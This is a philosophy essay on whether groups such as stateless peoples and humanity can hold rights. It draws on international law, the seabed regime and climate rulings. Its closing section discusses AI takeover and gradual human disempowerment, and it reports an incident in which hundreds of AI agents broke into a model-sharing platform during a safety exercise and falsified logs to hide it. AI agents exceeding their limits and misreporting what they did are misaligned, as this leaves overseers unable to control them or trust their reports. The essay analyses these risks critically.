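Other sceptics doubt that the groups are defined clearly enough to hold rights. Some Yazidis, for instance, speak Kurdish but regard themselves as a separate people, so anyone listing the Kurds' rights has to decide whether to count them as Kurds. Humanity's membership is clearer than any nation's, because every living person plainly belongs to it, although people may disagree about whether future generations do.

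### Groups that can make up their minds

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent in its own right only if it can form beliefs and aims, act on them, and keep its beliefs reasonably consistent. They show that ordinary voting cannot guarantee this consistency.

Suppose a stateless people has a council of three, Azad, Berfin and Ciwan, and a government offers the people limited autonomy. All three agree that the council should accept if the government will keep its word and the region can fund itself, and otherwise refuse.

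| | Will the government keep its word? | Can the region pay its own way? | Accept the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Azad** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Berfin** | Yes | No | No |
| **Ciwan** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority view is that both conditions for accepting hold, and the majority still votes to refuse. The same contradiction can arise if the council settles the questions at separate meetings. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the two conditions, the contradiction would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

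If the council voted only on the offer, it would refuse, but it could not tell the government why, because a majority thinks the government trustworthy and a majority thinks the region solvent. If it voted only on the two conditions and drew the conclusion from them, it would accept an offer that two of its three members oppose. Requiring unanimity would leave it without an answer to any of the three questions. Hobbes noticed this problem and described an assembly in which everyone has a veto as a "mute person". He defended majority rule by arguing that the larger number cancels out the smaller and leaves a surplus that nobody contradicts. This works for one question at a time, but it fails when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can always give a full set of consistent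 answers.

Pettit concludes that a group that must act consistently over time needs procedures or officials that sometimes overrule the majority view on a particular question. The group's judgments are then its own, not just a count of its members' opinions. Miklosi could therefore use the theory to explain how a state might be responsible for inequalities that no citizen is to blame for. List and Pettit think an organised group counts as a person and has rights if it can take on obligations and hold others to theirs, though it has only rights that benefit individual people.

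A group does not need a state to hold rights, since a church or a trade union can qualify. A stateless people's council could too, if it adopted the right procedures. But the council would hold the rights, not the people, and a council can come to care more about its own survival than about the people it speaks for. Humanity as a whole has no body that could qualify on its behalf. The United Nations General Assembly votes by country, and most of its resolutions are not binding.

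It is less clear that a right-holder has to be an agent. A person can hold contradictory opinions about tax without losing any rights, and a newborn has rights without having any opinions. Consistency matters when a group makes promises or takes the blame. List and Pettit's theory is therefore more convincing about which groups can have duties than about which can have rights.

### Groups that could govern themselves

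In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman focus on a group's right to govern itself. They hold that a state is legitimate if it adequately protects its own people's human rights and respects those of outsiders, and that any group willing and able to perform these functions has a claim to self-determination, even if it has no state and no shared language or culture. They would even allow a region to secede from a just state that has done it no wrong, provided that both the new state and what remains of the old one could perform these functions.

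The Kurds of northern Iraq have had their own parliament and armed forces since the early 1990s. In a 2017 referendum, more than 90 per cent of voters chose independence, but the Iraqi government rejected the result and sent troops to retake disputed territory. On Altman and Wellman's view, the justice of the Kurdish claim would depend on how well the region protects the rights of its inhabitants, including journalists and minorities, and on whether the rest of Iraq could function without it. The Kurds of Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Syria have no common institutions, so their claim as one people would be weaker.

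The test of whether a group can run a state is hard on peoples who have never had the chance to govern themselves. A government that bans a minority's parties and closes its schools may leave the minority unable to run a state, and could then cite that inability as a reason to keep ruling it. A defender of the test would have to count the abilities the group would have had without such treatment, which is fair, but those abilities are difficult to judge.

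Humanity does not pass this test, because nearly two hundred states perform these functions for separate populations and nothing performs them for everyone. But the test applies only to the right to govern. A patient who is too ill to manage his own affairs still has a right not to be robbed. Similarly, a group that could not run a state may still have a right that others not destroy what its members share.

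The table sets out what each account implies.

| Account | What a group needs | A stateless nation | Humanity | Does holding the right take a representative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | Someone whom every member has authorised | Only if its members agree on one | No | Yes |
| Friend and enemy | Readiness to decide for itself whom to fight | If it does so | No, unless a non-human enemy appears | Yes, since someone must decide |
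| Joint right | A shared interest weighty enough to justify a duty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single body | An identity and interests beyond those of its members | Plausibly | Doubtful | No |
| Group agency | Procedures that produce consistent judgments | Its organisations may qualify | No | Yes, or some equivalent procedure |
| Ability to govern | Capacity and will to do what a legitimate state does | If it has them | No | Not in advance, but it must be able to set up institutions |

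Even on the joint view, a group needs a representative to use some of its rights. Millions of people cannot sign a treaty or choose between federation and independence without some way of deciding. A group without a representative is in a weak position to bargain or complain, but the lack of one also protects it in one respect, because nobody can give its rights away. For example, if no one may act for humanity, no government or company can claim that humanity has consented to anything.

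### Rights that nobody enforces

A statist might reply that these are rights in name only, since no one will enforce them. The best evidence for this comes from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) by the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany and was stateless for years. The French and American revolutionaries had proclaimed the Rights of Man as inalienable and independent of any government. But Arendt found that when large numbers of Europeans lost their citizenship between the world wars, no authority protected these rights and no institution would guarantee them. The few groups that campaigned for human rights reminded her of societies for the prevention of cruelty to animals.

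In 1942 the US army interned Japanese Americans on the West Coast, and many had to sell their property at very low prices. Arendt observes that a Japanese American who was already in jail for a crime kept his property and his lawyer. His sentence gave him a legal standing that his innocent neighbours had lost. Refugees in Europe concluded that they should demand rights as Poles, Jews or Germans, not as human beings.

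Arendt says that people became aware of "a right to have rights" only in these years. In the same sentence, which Verso's *Nothing but human* quotes, she also speaks of a right "to belong to some kind of organized community". According to a passage in For Work / Against Work, an online collection of writing about work, the calamity was losing "a community willing and able to guarantee any rights whatsoever".

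Arendt's account of statelessness gives only limited support to the view that rights require a state. If people had no rights without a state, a government that stripped them of citizenship would end their rights without violating any. Arendt plainly thinks it does them a terrible wrong, so the right to have rights must be one that people hold without a state. She thought humanity would have to guarantee this right, and she was not sure that it could. The refugees she describes became more attached to their nationality after losing their state, which also counts against the idea that a state creates the group.

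Onora O'Neill's objection concerns duties rather than policing. Every claim-right corresponds to a duty that somebody must have. Everyone has a duty not to assault Inés, so if a man assaults her, she knows who has wronged her. But if she has a right to medicine and nobody has the job of providing it, she can't tell who has failed her. O'Neill therefore regards such a claim as incomplete until someone assigns the duty. In *Global justice*, O'Neill (2004) adds that whoever has the duty must be able to carry it out, so assigning it to states or to "the international community" is no use if they lack the power. She wants to consider a wider range of agents who might have that power.

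*Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* responds that a person needs to know more than who has the duty before she can make a claim. The objection therefore applies to abstract rights in general, not to welfare rights in particular. Freedom of speech, for example, binds everyone, but a journalist cannot tell from that whether a law against secret recordings violates it. This seems right, and it makes the objection less damaging, since few people would give up free speech just because courts have to work out the details.

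Most of the rights the Kurds might claim are complete even in O'Neill's sense. Everyone has a duty not to destroy their villages or ban their language. If they have a right to schools in Kurdish, the governments that tax them are the obvious providers, but it is harder to say who would owe them a state.

Humanity's rights raise a special difficulty, because everyone who could have the matching duties belongs to the group that holds the rights. This is unusual but not absurd. If one of five people who own a house together burns it down, he wrongs the other four. So each person, company and government can have a duty not to wreck something that all human beings share, even if nobody assigned that duty. The example does not show that a duty to make sacrifices to protect such a thing can also arise without being assigned.

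Having a right is different from being able to enforce it. If the police never catch a burglar, his victim still had a right to her property, which is why the burglary was a crime and not just bad luck. In Abizadeh's terms, enforcement is an instrumental condition of rights and not an existence condition. Nagel has to agree, since he thinks people have pre-political rights even where no one enforces them. A follower of Nagel can still deny that groups have rights, but needs a reason other than the lack of a sovereign.

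The distinction does not fully answer O'Neill, because her point is that an unassigned duty may not be anyone's duty yet. But people can owe something before anyone assigns it. If a woman is drowning in front of ten people who can swim, nobody in particular has the job of saving her, but they may not all do nothing. She has a claim that they settle who will go, and if nobody goes, all ten have wronged her. The comparison weakens as the group grows, because each of the ten knows what to do if the others hesitate, whereas one person among eight billion may achieve nothing by acting alone. Each of the eight billion first owes a share in deciding who will do what.

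## Rights that international law gives to peoples and to mankind

States have written rights for peoples, and even for mankind, into treaties that most countries have joined. These treaties test the claim that a group needs a state to hold rights. If Ruth's landlord wrongly keeps her deposit, it is clear who holds the right (she does), who owes the duty (he does), who may enforce the right (she may go to a tribunal) and what happens if he breaks the duty (the tribunal can make him pay). The same four questions are harder to answer for a stateless people or for mankind.

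### Peoples without a state

In 1966 the United Nations General Assembly adopted two human rights treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both begin with the same article, which gives all peoples a right of self-determination but does not define a people. Under this article, peoples may freely decide their political status, and nobody may deprive them of their means of subsistence. States that join the treaties, including those that govern colonies, must respect and promote the right of self-determination.

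International law is less clear about who may act on a people's right to self-determination. The Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in northern Alberta, complained to the UN's Human Rights Committee that oil and gas drilling had ruined the land it lived off. In 1990 the Committee decided that it could not consider self-determination, because that right belongs to peoples and only individuals may use its complaints procedure. Even if the Lubicon had the right as a people, nobody could assert it there. The Committee still ruled against Canada, for violating the individual right of members of minorities to enjoy their own culture.

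The African human rights system does better, because a regional commission may take a state to court on a people's behalf. It did so for the Ogiek, whom Kenya had evicted from the Mau Forest. The African Court ruled in 2017 that Kenya had violated their rights. In 2022 it ordered Kenya to pay them about 158 million shillings (some 1.3 million dollars at the time) and to return their ancestral land under a collective title. In 2025 the Ogiek were still trying to make Kenya comply.

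The best-known dispute concerns Western Sahara, a desert territory on the Atlantic that Spain colonised in 1884. As Spain prepared to leave, Morocco and Mauritania claimed historical ties to it, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for an opinion. In October 1975 the Court advised that the territory had not been ownerless before the Spanish came, because its tribes were socially and politically organised under chiefs who could represent them. Some tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco, but the Court found no tie of sovereignty that would override the inhabitants' right to decide their own future. The right of a people that had never had a state could therefore prevail in law over the claims of two states.

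The people of Western Sahara have not been able to exercise their right to self-determination. Within weeks of the International Court of Justice's 1975 opinion upholding that right, about 350,000 Moroccans marched across the border, and Spain agreed to hand over the administration to Morocco and Mauritania. The Polisario Front, the independence movement, fought both countries. Mauritania withdrew in 1979, but Morocco still controls most of the territory. The 1991 ceasefire agreement included a referendum, which has not been held because the two sides could not agree on who could vote. In October 2025 the UN Security Council took Morocco's proposal for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for negotiations.

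The right to self-determination has still had some effect. In October 2024 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's approval of trade and fisheries agreements with Morocco because the people of Western Sahara had not consented to them. It also allowed the Polisario Front to bring the case. But the court said the EU could presume the people's consent to an agreement that imposed no obligations on them and gave them a real share of the benefits. The EU and Morocco made a new arrangement a year later. A people has less protection if a court can presume its consent than if nobody may consent on its behalf.

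International law gives only some peoples a right to independence. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether Quebec could leave without the rest of the country's agreement. It held that international law gives this right to colonies and to peoples under foreign domination, and perhaps to peoples whom a state shuts out of government. Other peoples must exercise self-determination within existing states. For most Kurds, this means autonomy or language rights at best. The Treaty of Sèvres (1920) would have let the Kurds of eastern Anatolia apply for independence, but it never took effect, and the Treaty of Lausanne, which replaced it in 1923, did not mention them.

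### Mankind as the owner of the deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to nobody in particular and benefit everyone. The General Assembly adopted the idea in a 1970 declaration, which is cited in the preamble to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 2015). Under Articles 136 and 137 of the Convention (United Nations, *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*), the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, called the Area, and its minerals are "the common heritage of mankind". All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole. No state, company or person may claim any part of the Area, and nobody may recognise such a claim.

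The International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, acts on mankind's behalf. About 170 states and the European Union belong to it and sit in its Assembly, and 36 of them sit in its Council. It has granted contracts to explore for metals, but according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), it has not authorised any mining, and its members will still be negotiating the rules in 2027. The Authority resembles Hobbes's overseer of a bridge, except that its powers come from many governments, none of which has authority over the others.

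The Convention also requires the Authority to share the financial benefits of mining equitably, with particular regard for developing countries and for peoples who do not yet govern themselves. This duty covers the whole world without a world sovereign. Nagel could call it a bargain that governments happened to make. So far there is also nothing to distribute. A delegate quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) worried that mining might earn the Authority "little money". Even 100 million dollars a year would be just over one cent per person.

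The original terms were more favourable to poor countries. Mining companies would have had to sell their technology to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm, and member states would have had to help pay for its first mine. Limits on production would have protected countries that mine the same metals on land. The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join under them. A 1994 agreement removed these terms, along with a procedure that would have let three quarters of the members change the system for everyone.

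The 1994 agreement also divided the Council into voting groups that can block a decision. One group consists of four large consumers of the metals, and any three of them can stop a proposal that the Council's other 33 members support. The drafters reserved a seat in that group for the United States in case it joined. The agreement left mankind as the owner but changed the value of its ownership, and governments had no way to consult mankind about the change.

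Individuals cannot enforce the right themselves. Disputes go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, which hears cases from member states, the Authority and its contractors, so Honduras could sue there but Inés could not. The rules on compensation also have a gap, because a state is not liable for damage by a company it sponsors if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures. If a company sponsored by a careful state wrecks a stretch of seabed and then goes bankrupt, nobody has to pay for mankind's loss.

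### American licences

The United States never ratified the Convention. In 1980, Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act as a temporary measure until there was a treaty. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to mine in international waters, but disclaims American ownership of the seabed. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, a NOAA spokeswoman gives the agency's position that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. On this view, the metals, like fish in the open ocean, belong to nobody until someone takes them.

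The Act mattered little until April 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary, and other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría found that, in the main mining zone between Hawaii and Mexico, American applications and licences cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has designated. The applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority holds in reserve for the Enterprise.

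By mid-November 2026, NOAA had certified one of the subsidiary's applications to explore, meaning it had found the company qualified but had not yet given it a licence. Two conservation groups were challenging the certification in court because NOAA had not published the documents behind it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December on another application, which also covers commercial mining. If NOAA certifies that application, an environmental review comes next, according to a PJ Media column, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

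Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) notes that the legality of such mining is disputed. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but a rule can also bind other states if it has become customary law, meaning that states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires it. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) presents the argument that mining without the Authority violates customary law. The United States voted for the 1970 declaration, no country voted against it, and no other country is known to accept applications of this kind.

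However, General Assembly declarations are not binding in themselves, and the one on the seabed left the details to a future treaty, which the United States then rejected. In the early 1980s several other industrial countries passed their own seabed mining laws. The critics seem to have a stronger case for the principle that nobody may take the seabed for themselves than for the claim that states outside the treaty must obey the Authority it created.

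The Authority has responded cautiously. In July 2025 its Council asked for information about contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The inquiry came to focus on two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company, which hold exploration contracts with the Authority and are sponsored by Tonga and Naoero, the Pacific state long known as Nauru. Both companies sued the Authority. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority in July 2026 to observe due process and explain its questions to the company from Naoero. It did not grant the company's request to suspend the inquiry. Hong (2026) argues in *Before Exploitation Begins* that the orders preserve the Authority's supervisory role. Also in July 2026, the Council extended the Naoero company's exploration contract, and the Assembly failed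 to agree on whether to ask the Chamber if mining outside the system is lawful.

Member states can enforce the rules on seabed mining more effectively than the International Seabed Authority can. They may not recognise anyone's rights to minerals taken outside the treaty's system, so if metals mined under an American licence reach a smelter in Japan, which is a member, Japan should not treat the company as their owner. Pogge objected that foreign courts treat a dictator's oil sales as valid, whereas this treaty requires states to refuse recognition.

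Canada may have a duty as well. Article 139 requires member states to ensure that their nationals, and any companies their nationals effectively control, comply with the Convention. The Metals Company is Canadian and Canada is a member, so Hondurans could ask why Canada allows the company's American subsidiary to apply, even though they don't share a state with Canadians. Canada might reply that the subsidiary is under American control, and the Authority's members are still negotiating what effective control means.

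### Obligations owed to all states

Under international law, usually only an injured state may complain. The ICJ described an exception in 1970, in a case about the bankruptcy of Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders and lost because only Canada could claim for the company. The Court contrasted this with obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"), which a state owes to the international community as a whole. Its examples included the prohibitions of aggression, genocide and slavery. Every state has a legal interest in seeing that others keep these obligations.

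The Gambia relied on a similar idea in 2019, when it sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia is in West Africa and had suffered no injury. In 2022 the Court allowed the case to go ahead because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others' compliance. The Rohingya had no state to act for them, and most had no citizenship, but another state could sue Myanmar over its treatment of them.

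This exception helps less when a court has no jurisdiction over the wrongdoer. In a case decided in 1995, Portugal challenged a treaty in which Australia and Indonesia had shared out the oil off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. The Court agreed that the duty to respect self-determination is owed to all states, but it refused to decide the case because it would have had to rule on the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. The East Timorese voted for independence in 1999 and gained it in 2002 without the help of a court ruling.

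In July 2025 the Court applied the idea to the climate. The General Assembly, urged by the island state of Vanuatu, had asked for an advisory opinion on what states must do about greenhouse gases. The judges unanimously answered that customary law requires every state to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate system. States owe this duty to all other states because they all share an interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Parties to the climate treaties also owe their treaty duties to all the other parties.

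If a large emitter breached this duty and Honduras lost a harbour to the rising sea, both Honduras and landlocked Mongolia could demand that the emitter stop. Honduras could also claim compensation for itself if it showed a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. Mongolia, having lost nothing, could claim only for the benefit of those who were harmed. The opinion is not binding, though states and courts can rely on it. The judges said that whether individuals can bring such claims depends mainly on particular treaties. The duty protects people, but states hold the right to demand that others perform it, so the opinion supports the idea that mankind can hold a right less strongly than the seabed treaty does.

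### Whether the rights really belong to states

| | Self-determination of a stateless people | Minerals of the deep seabed | Protection of the climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the right?** | The people | Mankind as a whole | All states |
| **Who owes the duty?** | All states, above all the one in control | Member states and their nationals, and perhaps everyone | All states |
| **Who may act on it?** | Other states and, in some courts, a movement or commission | The Authority and its members | Any state |
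| **What has happened on breach?** | Opinions, lost trade agreements and occasionally independence | An inquiry and lawsuits, but no penalty for the United States | An opinion, but no compensation from one state to another |

A statist can accept every entry in the table and argue that states created these rights and speak for the holders. Governments offered the Kurds the prospect of a state and dropped it three years later, and they rewrote mankind's rights in the seabed in 1994. On this reading, a right of mankind is a set of promises between governments, which are free to change them or withdraw from them.

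A state cannot always withdraw from a treaty that protects these rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was withdrawing, the Human Rights Committee answered that no party could, because the rights belong to the people who live in its territory. A state can leave the Law of the Sea Convention on a year's notice, but the members have agreed never to amend its principle of common heritage. Duties under customary law continue after a state leaves a treaty. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, but on the ICJ's reasoning it still has a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

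A right does not belong to someone just because they created it. If a grandmother puts money in trust for her grandchildren and appoints a bank to manage it, the grandchildren have a right to the money, even if they did not ask for it and are too young to understand it. Mankind's position is similar, with the Authority in place of the bank. But the grandchildren, or someone acting for them, could sue the bank if it neglected them, whereas only a member state can sue the Authority on mankind's behalf, and the member states also run the Authority. This is a serious weakness in mankind's right, but the right still exists, just as a child whose only guardian is careless still owns her money.

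The critic of statism can therefore say that international law already gives rights to a body without a state, and that the institution acting for that body has no army or police and is far from sovereign. This refutes the claim that a group needs its own state to hold a legal right. It does not show that groups could hold such rights in a world without states, because states made all the treaties and customs in question.

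Legal recognition is also weak evidence of moral rights, because lawmakers can give legal rights to almost anything. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two guardians to speak for it. Few philosophers would infer from the statute alone that the river has moral rights. But Pardo gave his reasons for sharing the seabed fifteen years before the Convention. He feared that countries with the technology would take it for themselves and leave the others with nothing, an objection that did not depend on a treaty.

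## The claim that humanity not be disempowered by AI

If mankind can own the metals of the deep seabed, it may also have a right to control its own affairs. Humanity is disempowered when people lose effective influence over the decisions and institutions that shape their lives, and some researchers fear that artificial intelligence will cause this. No treaty gives humanity a right against disempowerment, so the case for such a right has to be moral.

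### What people fear

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that AI systems might do to people:

- Domination: the systems have illegitimate power over people, and so can make them do things they would not otherwise do.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build a good life, for example by finding food and shelter or forming friendships.
- Disenfranchisement: human beings lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

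Power over others is not always domination. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. But on Philip Pettit's account, the ability to interfere at will is enough for domination, even if it is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

Bales is mainly concerned with takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. According to the usual argument for this risk, companies will probably build some systems that choose their actions to achieve a goal. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so many such systems would try to get them. Nobody yet knows how to make sure the goals are good for people. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and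 that the case for expecting this is speculative.

Since he wrote, AI agents have begun to evade the limits people set for them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal it. This falls far short of taking over a country, but it makes one part of the argument less speculative.

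People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, governments and firms will have less reason to care what people want. Each step may look sensible. If a ministry hands over to AI each year a tenth of the decisions its officials still make, the officials will make fewer than half of the original decisions after seven years and fewer than a tenth after twenty-two, without anyone having decided to give up control.

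### Four different claims

The demand that AI not disempower humanity can mean at least four things:

- Each person has a right not to be dominated, which she holds against everyone.
- Each citizen may demand that her own state keep authority in the hands of human beings who answer to its citizens. This is the domestic claim.
- Each people has a right to self-determination, which it holds as a group, mainly against states.
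- All human beings together hold one right to keep their influence over the course of civilisation. They hold it against anyone who could take that influence away.

Suppose a company in Toronto gained control of Honduras's courts, police and tax office through the AI systems it supplies. It would dominate individual Hondurans and end their self-determination as a people. But human beings would still be in charge, so humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence, so if one man used AI to rule the world, humanity as a species would keep its influence, although nearly every human being would have lost theirs.

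Peter Jones distinguishes rights that a group holds as a single body from rights that its members hold jointly. The dictator might not violate the right not to be disempowered if humanity holds it as a single body, but he clearly does if all human beings hold it jointly, and this joint right is the one worth defending.

Suppose instead that AI systems ran every government well and had set up institutions to stop themselves from interfering in people's private lives, a possibility Bales mentions. Nobody would be poor or afraid, and arguably nobody would be dominated. But no election, strike or book would change where society was going. Any complaint would belong to human beings jointly. A society that people direct is a public good. One person's interest in an eight-billionth of the influence is too small to require whole industries to give up a profitable technology, but everyone's interests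 together may be enough. So the complaint seems to pass Joseph Raz's test for a joint right.

Even if Inés has practically no influence over civilisation now, disempowerment by AI would take away her chance of gaining some. Workers, women and colonised peoples once had very little influence, and they won more partly by refusing to cooperate, which works only while somebody needs their cooperation.

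Some losses of human control are worse than others. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from the loss of democratic control. The joint right therefore protects people's influence rather than whatever human authority exists.

### A clerk in another country

Suppose Inés finds a job as a clerk in the Honduran land registry. The government licenses an AI system from the company in Toronto where the engineer works. The system decides on land titles, taxes and benefits, and sets the clerks' shifts and pay. Ten officials are supposed to check its 4,000 decisions a day, which gives them 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Soon they approve everything. The ministry then closes the department that used to do the work, and within a few years nobody in Honduras could do it without the system. Other AI systems write the updates that the company's engineers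 install from Toronto. One day the system cuts Inés's pay and refuses her a tax rebate. Neither her manager nor the engineer can tell her why.

Parts of this are already familiar. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel found that developing countries often depend on technologies they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. The table shows what Inés could demand under each theory.

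| Theory | What Inés can demand | From whom | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint authorship (Nagel) | Reasons for the rules and for any arbitrary inequality | Honduras | It forces her to obey and acts in her name |
| State coercion (Blake) | A justification consistent with her autonomy, including how her share compares with others' | Honduras | It coerces her on a continuing basis through its laws |
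| Reciprocity (Sangiovanni) | A fair share of what the country's public goods make possible | Other residents of Honduras | She helps to provide those goods |
| Systemic coercion (Valentini) | A justification or reform of the rules that leave her dependent on the system | Everyone who upholds those rules, in any country | The rules avoidably limit her freedom |
| Inclusion (Cohen and Sabel) | Consultation, and some weight for her interests | Whoever sets international rules for such systems | The rules have serious consequences for her |
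| Harm (Pogge) | Reform and compensation, if the rules leave her in severe poverty | Governments that uphold the rules, and their citizens | They harm her by imposing unjust rules |
| Cosmopolitanism (Beitz, Caney) | Whatever a Canadian could demand as a matter of justice | Everyone, through institutions they ought to build | The country of her birth is an accident |
| Joint right (Raz) | That nobody destroy human control over society | Anyone able to destroy it | She shares a weighty interest with all other human beings |

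Nearly all these theories also give her basic rights against everyone. The first three let her demand equality only within Honduras, and the others let her demand it more widely. On the joint-right view, she has no complaint about her pay itself, because a pay cut in one office doesn't threaten human control over society. She can complain only as one of billions of people about a general trend that the registry contributes to.

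The claim on her own state is also the easiest to press. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a Dutch algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by mistakenly requiring them to repay child benefits, and how the government eventually had to resign. Dutch people could force the resignation because the government needed their parliament's support. Hondurans might bring down their own government over the registry, but they could not remove the managers in Toronto.

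### Many claims but not one

Nagel's article does not discuss AI, but his view has fairly clear implications for Inés. Honduras makes her obey the registry's decisions and expects her to accept them as partly her own, so it has to be able to tell her why she should. Honduras can't do this if no official understands the system. It could fix this by employing people who can explain the decisions and overrule them.

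This supports the domestic claim, though not in its strongest form. If a system gave Inés good reasons and Hondurans could change or replace it, Nagel's condition might be met without a human official deciding each case. But the condition rules out a system that nobody can explain and citizens cannot change, because it would be absurd to say that they had authored its decisions.

Nagel also holds that everyone has some basic pre-political rights. The Toronto company may not help anyone enslave or silence Hondurans, whatever its contract with their government allows. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) has a similar structure. It argues from the rights to life and security that people have a right under international law to have their own states protect them from catastrophic harm by AI. It adds that people have a right to protection from mass murder and genocide "as a group and species".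 The treaty on genocide, however, protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups and doesn't mention the species. A right of the species would also add little to everyone's individual right to life.

Nagel's view therefore supports a domestic claim for the citizens of each state and basic rights for every person, but not a claim that human beings hold together. This would matter if voters in 150 countries freely handed their governments over to AI systems that respected everyone's basic rights. On Nagel's view, those voters would have wronged nobody. People in the other forty or so countries might then have to hand over their own governments too, because trade, finance and war moved too fast for human officials. If humanity has a joint right, they could object that the 150 countries had given away something that was not theirs alone.

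Competition causes the same difficulty even if no country wants to give up control. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warns that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. A citizen may demand that her state keep people in charge, but this is little help if it fears losing a war by doing so.

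Nagel has a partial answer, because he accepts that protecting basic rights may require international institutions short of a world government. If a race to automate armies threatened people's lives, states would have a duty to work together to restrain it. But this duty would protect people's influence only to the extent that their lives and freedoms depended on it.

### A claim to benefit and a claim to a say

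A claim against disempowerment differs from a claim to share in what AI produces. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the second in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, arguing that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, whether or not they helped create them. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

Their paper opens with two inventions. In the early 1600s, a family of London surgeons developed the first successful obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than a century, while women and babies died in difficult births. In 1959, an engineer at Volvo designed the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the patent for free. Drivers worldwide benefited without having any say in its design, which hardly mattered because a seat belt does not determine anyone's pay.

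Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim to benefit from a right to a say in governing a technology, and from a demand for measures to control its risks. They think that such claims are probably also true of many advanced technologies, but they do not argue for them. They support the claim to benefit with five arguments:

- People need technology to secure human rights such as health and education. This argument starts from a minimal concern for others that Nagel also accepts, and it stops applying once everyone's rights are secure.
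- Developers can do enormous good at a cost that is small by comparison.
- It is unfair that a person's prospects depend so heavily on where she was born, and sharing technology would make them fairer.
- Every invention draws on knowledge that people have built up over thousands of years, and on the work of many others today, so inventors owe something in return.
- The world economy has coercive rules and deeply affects people who never chose to join it. It is also unjust as it stands, and those with the power to reduce the injustice ought to use it.

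Some of these arguments support a claim to a say in how AI develops better than others. The argument from doing good might count against such a claim, if AI systems made better decisions than people. Those who contributed to human knowledge deserve a return, but it could take the form of money, as it would under Pogge's resources dividend. The argument from birth applies more easily. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, so a person's country also affects her chance of influencing AI's development. The argument from the world economy applies best, because it holds that power over people needs a justification.

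Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how to share the benefits of AI. They mention free or cheap access to it and a trust that would pass some of the profits to everyone alive. Suppose such a trust paid Inés 20 dollars a month out of the Toronto company's profits. She would be better off, but she still could not find out why the system cut her pay or do anything about it.

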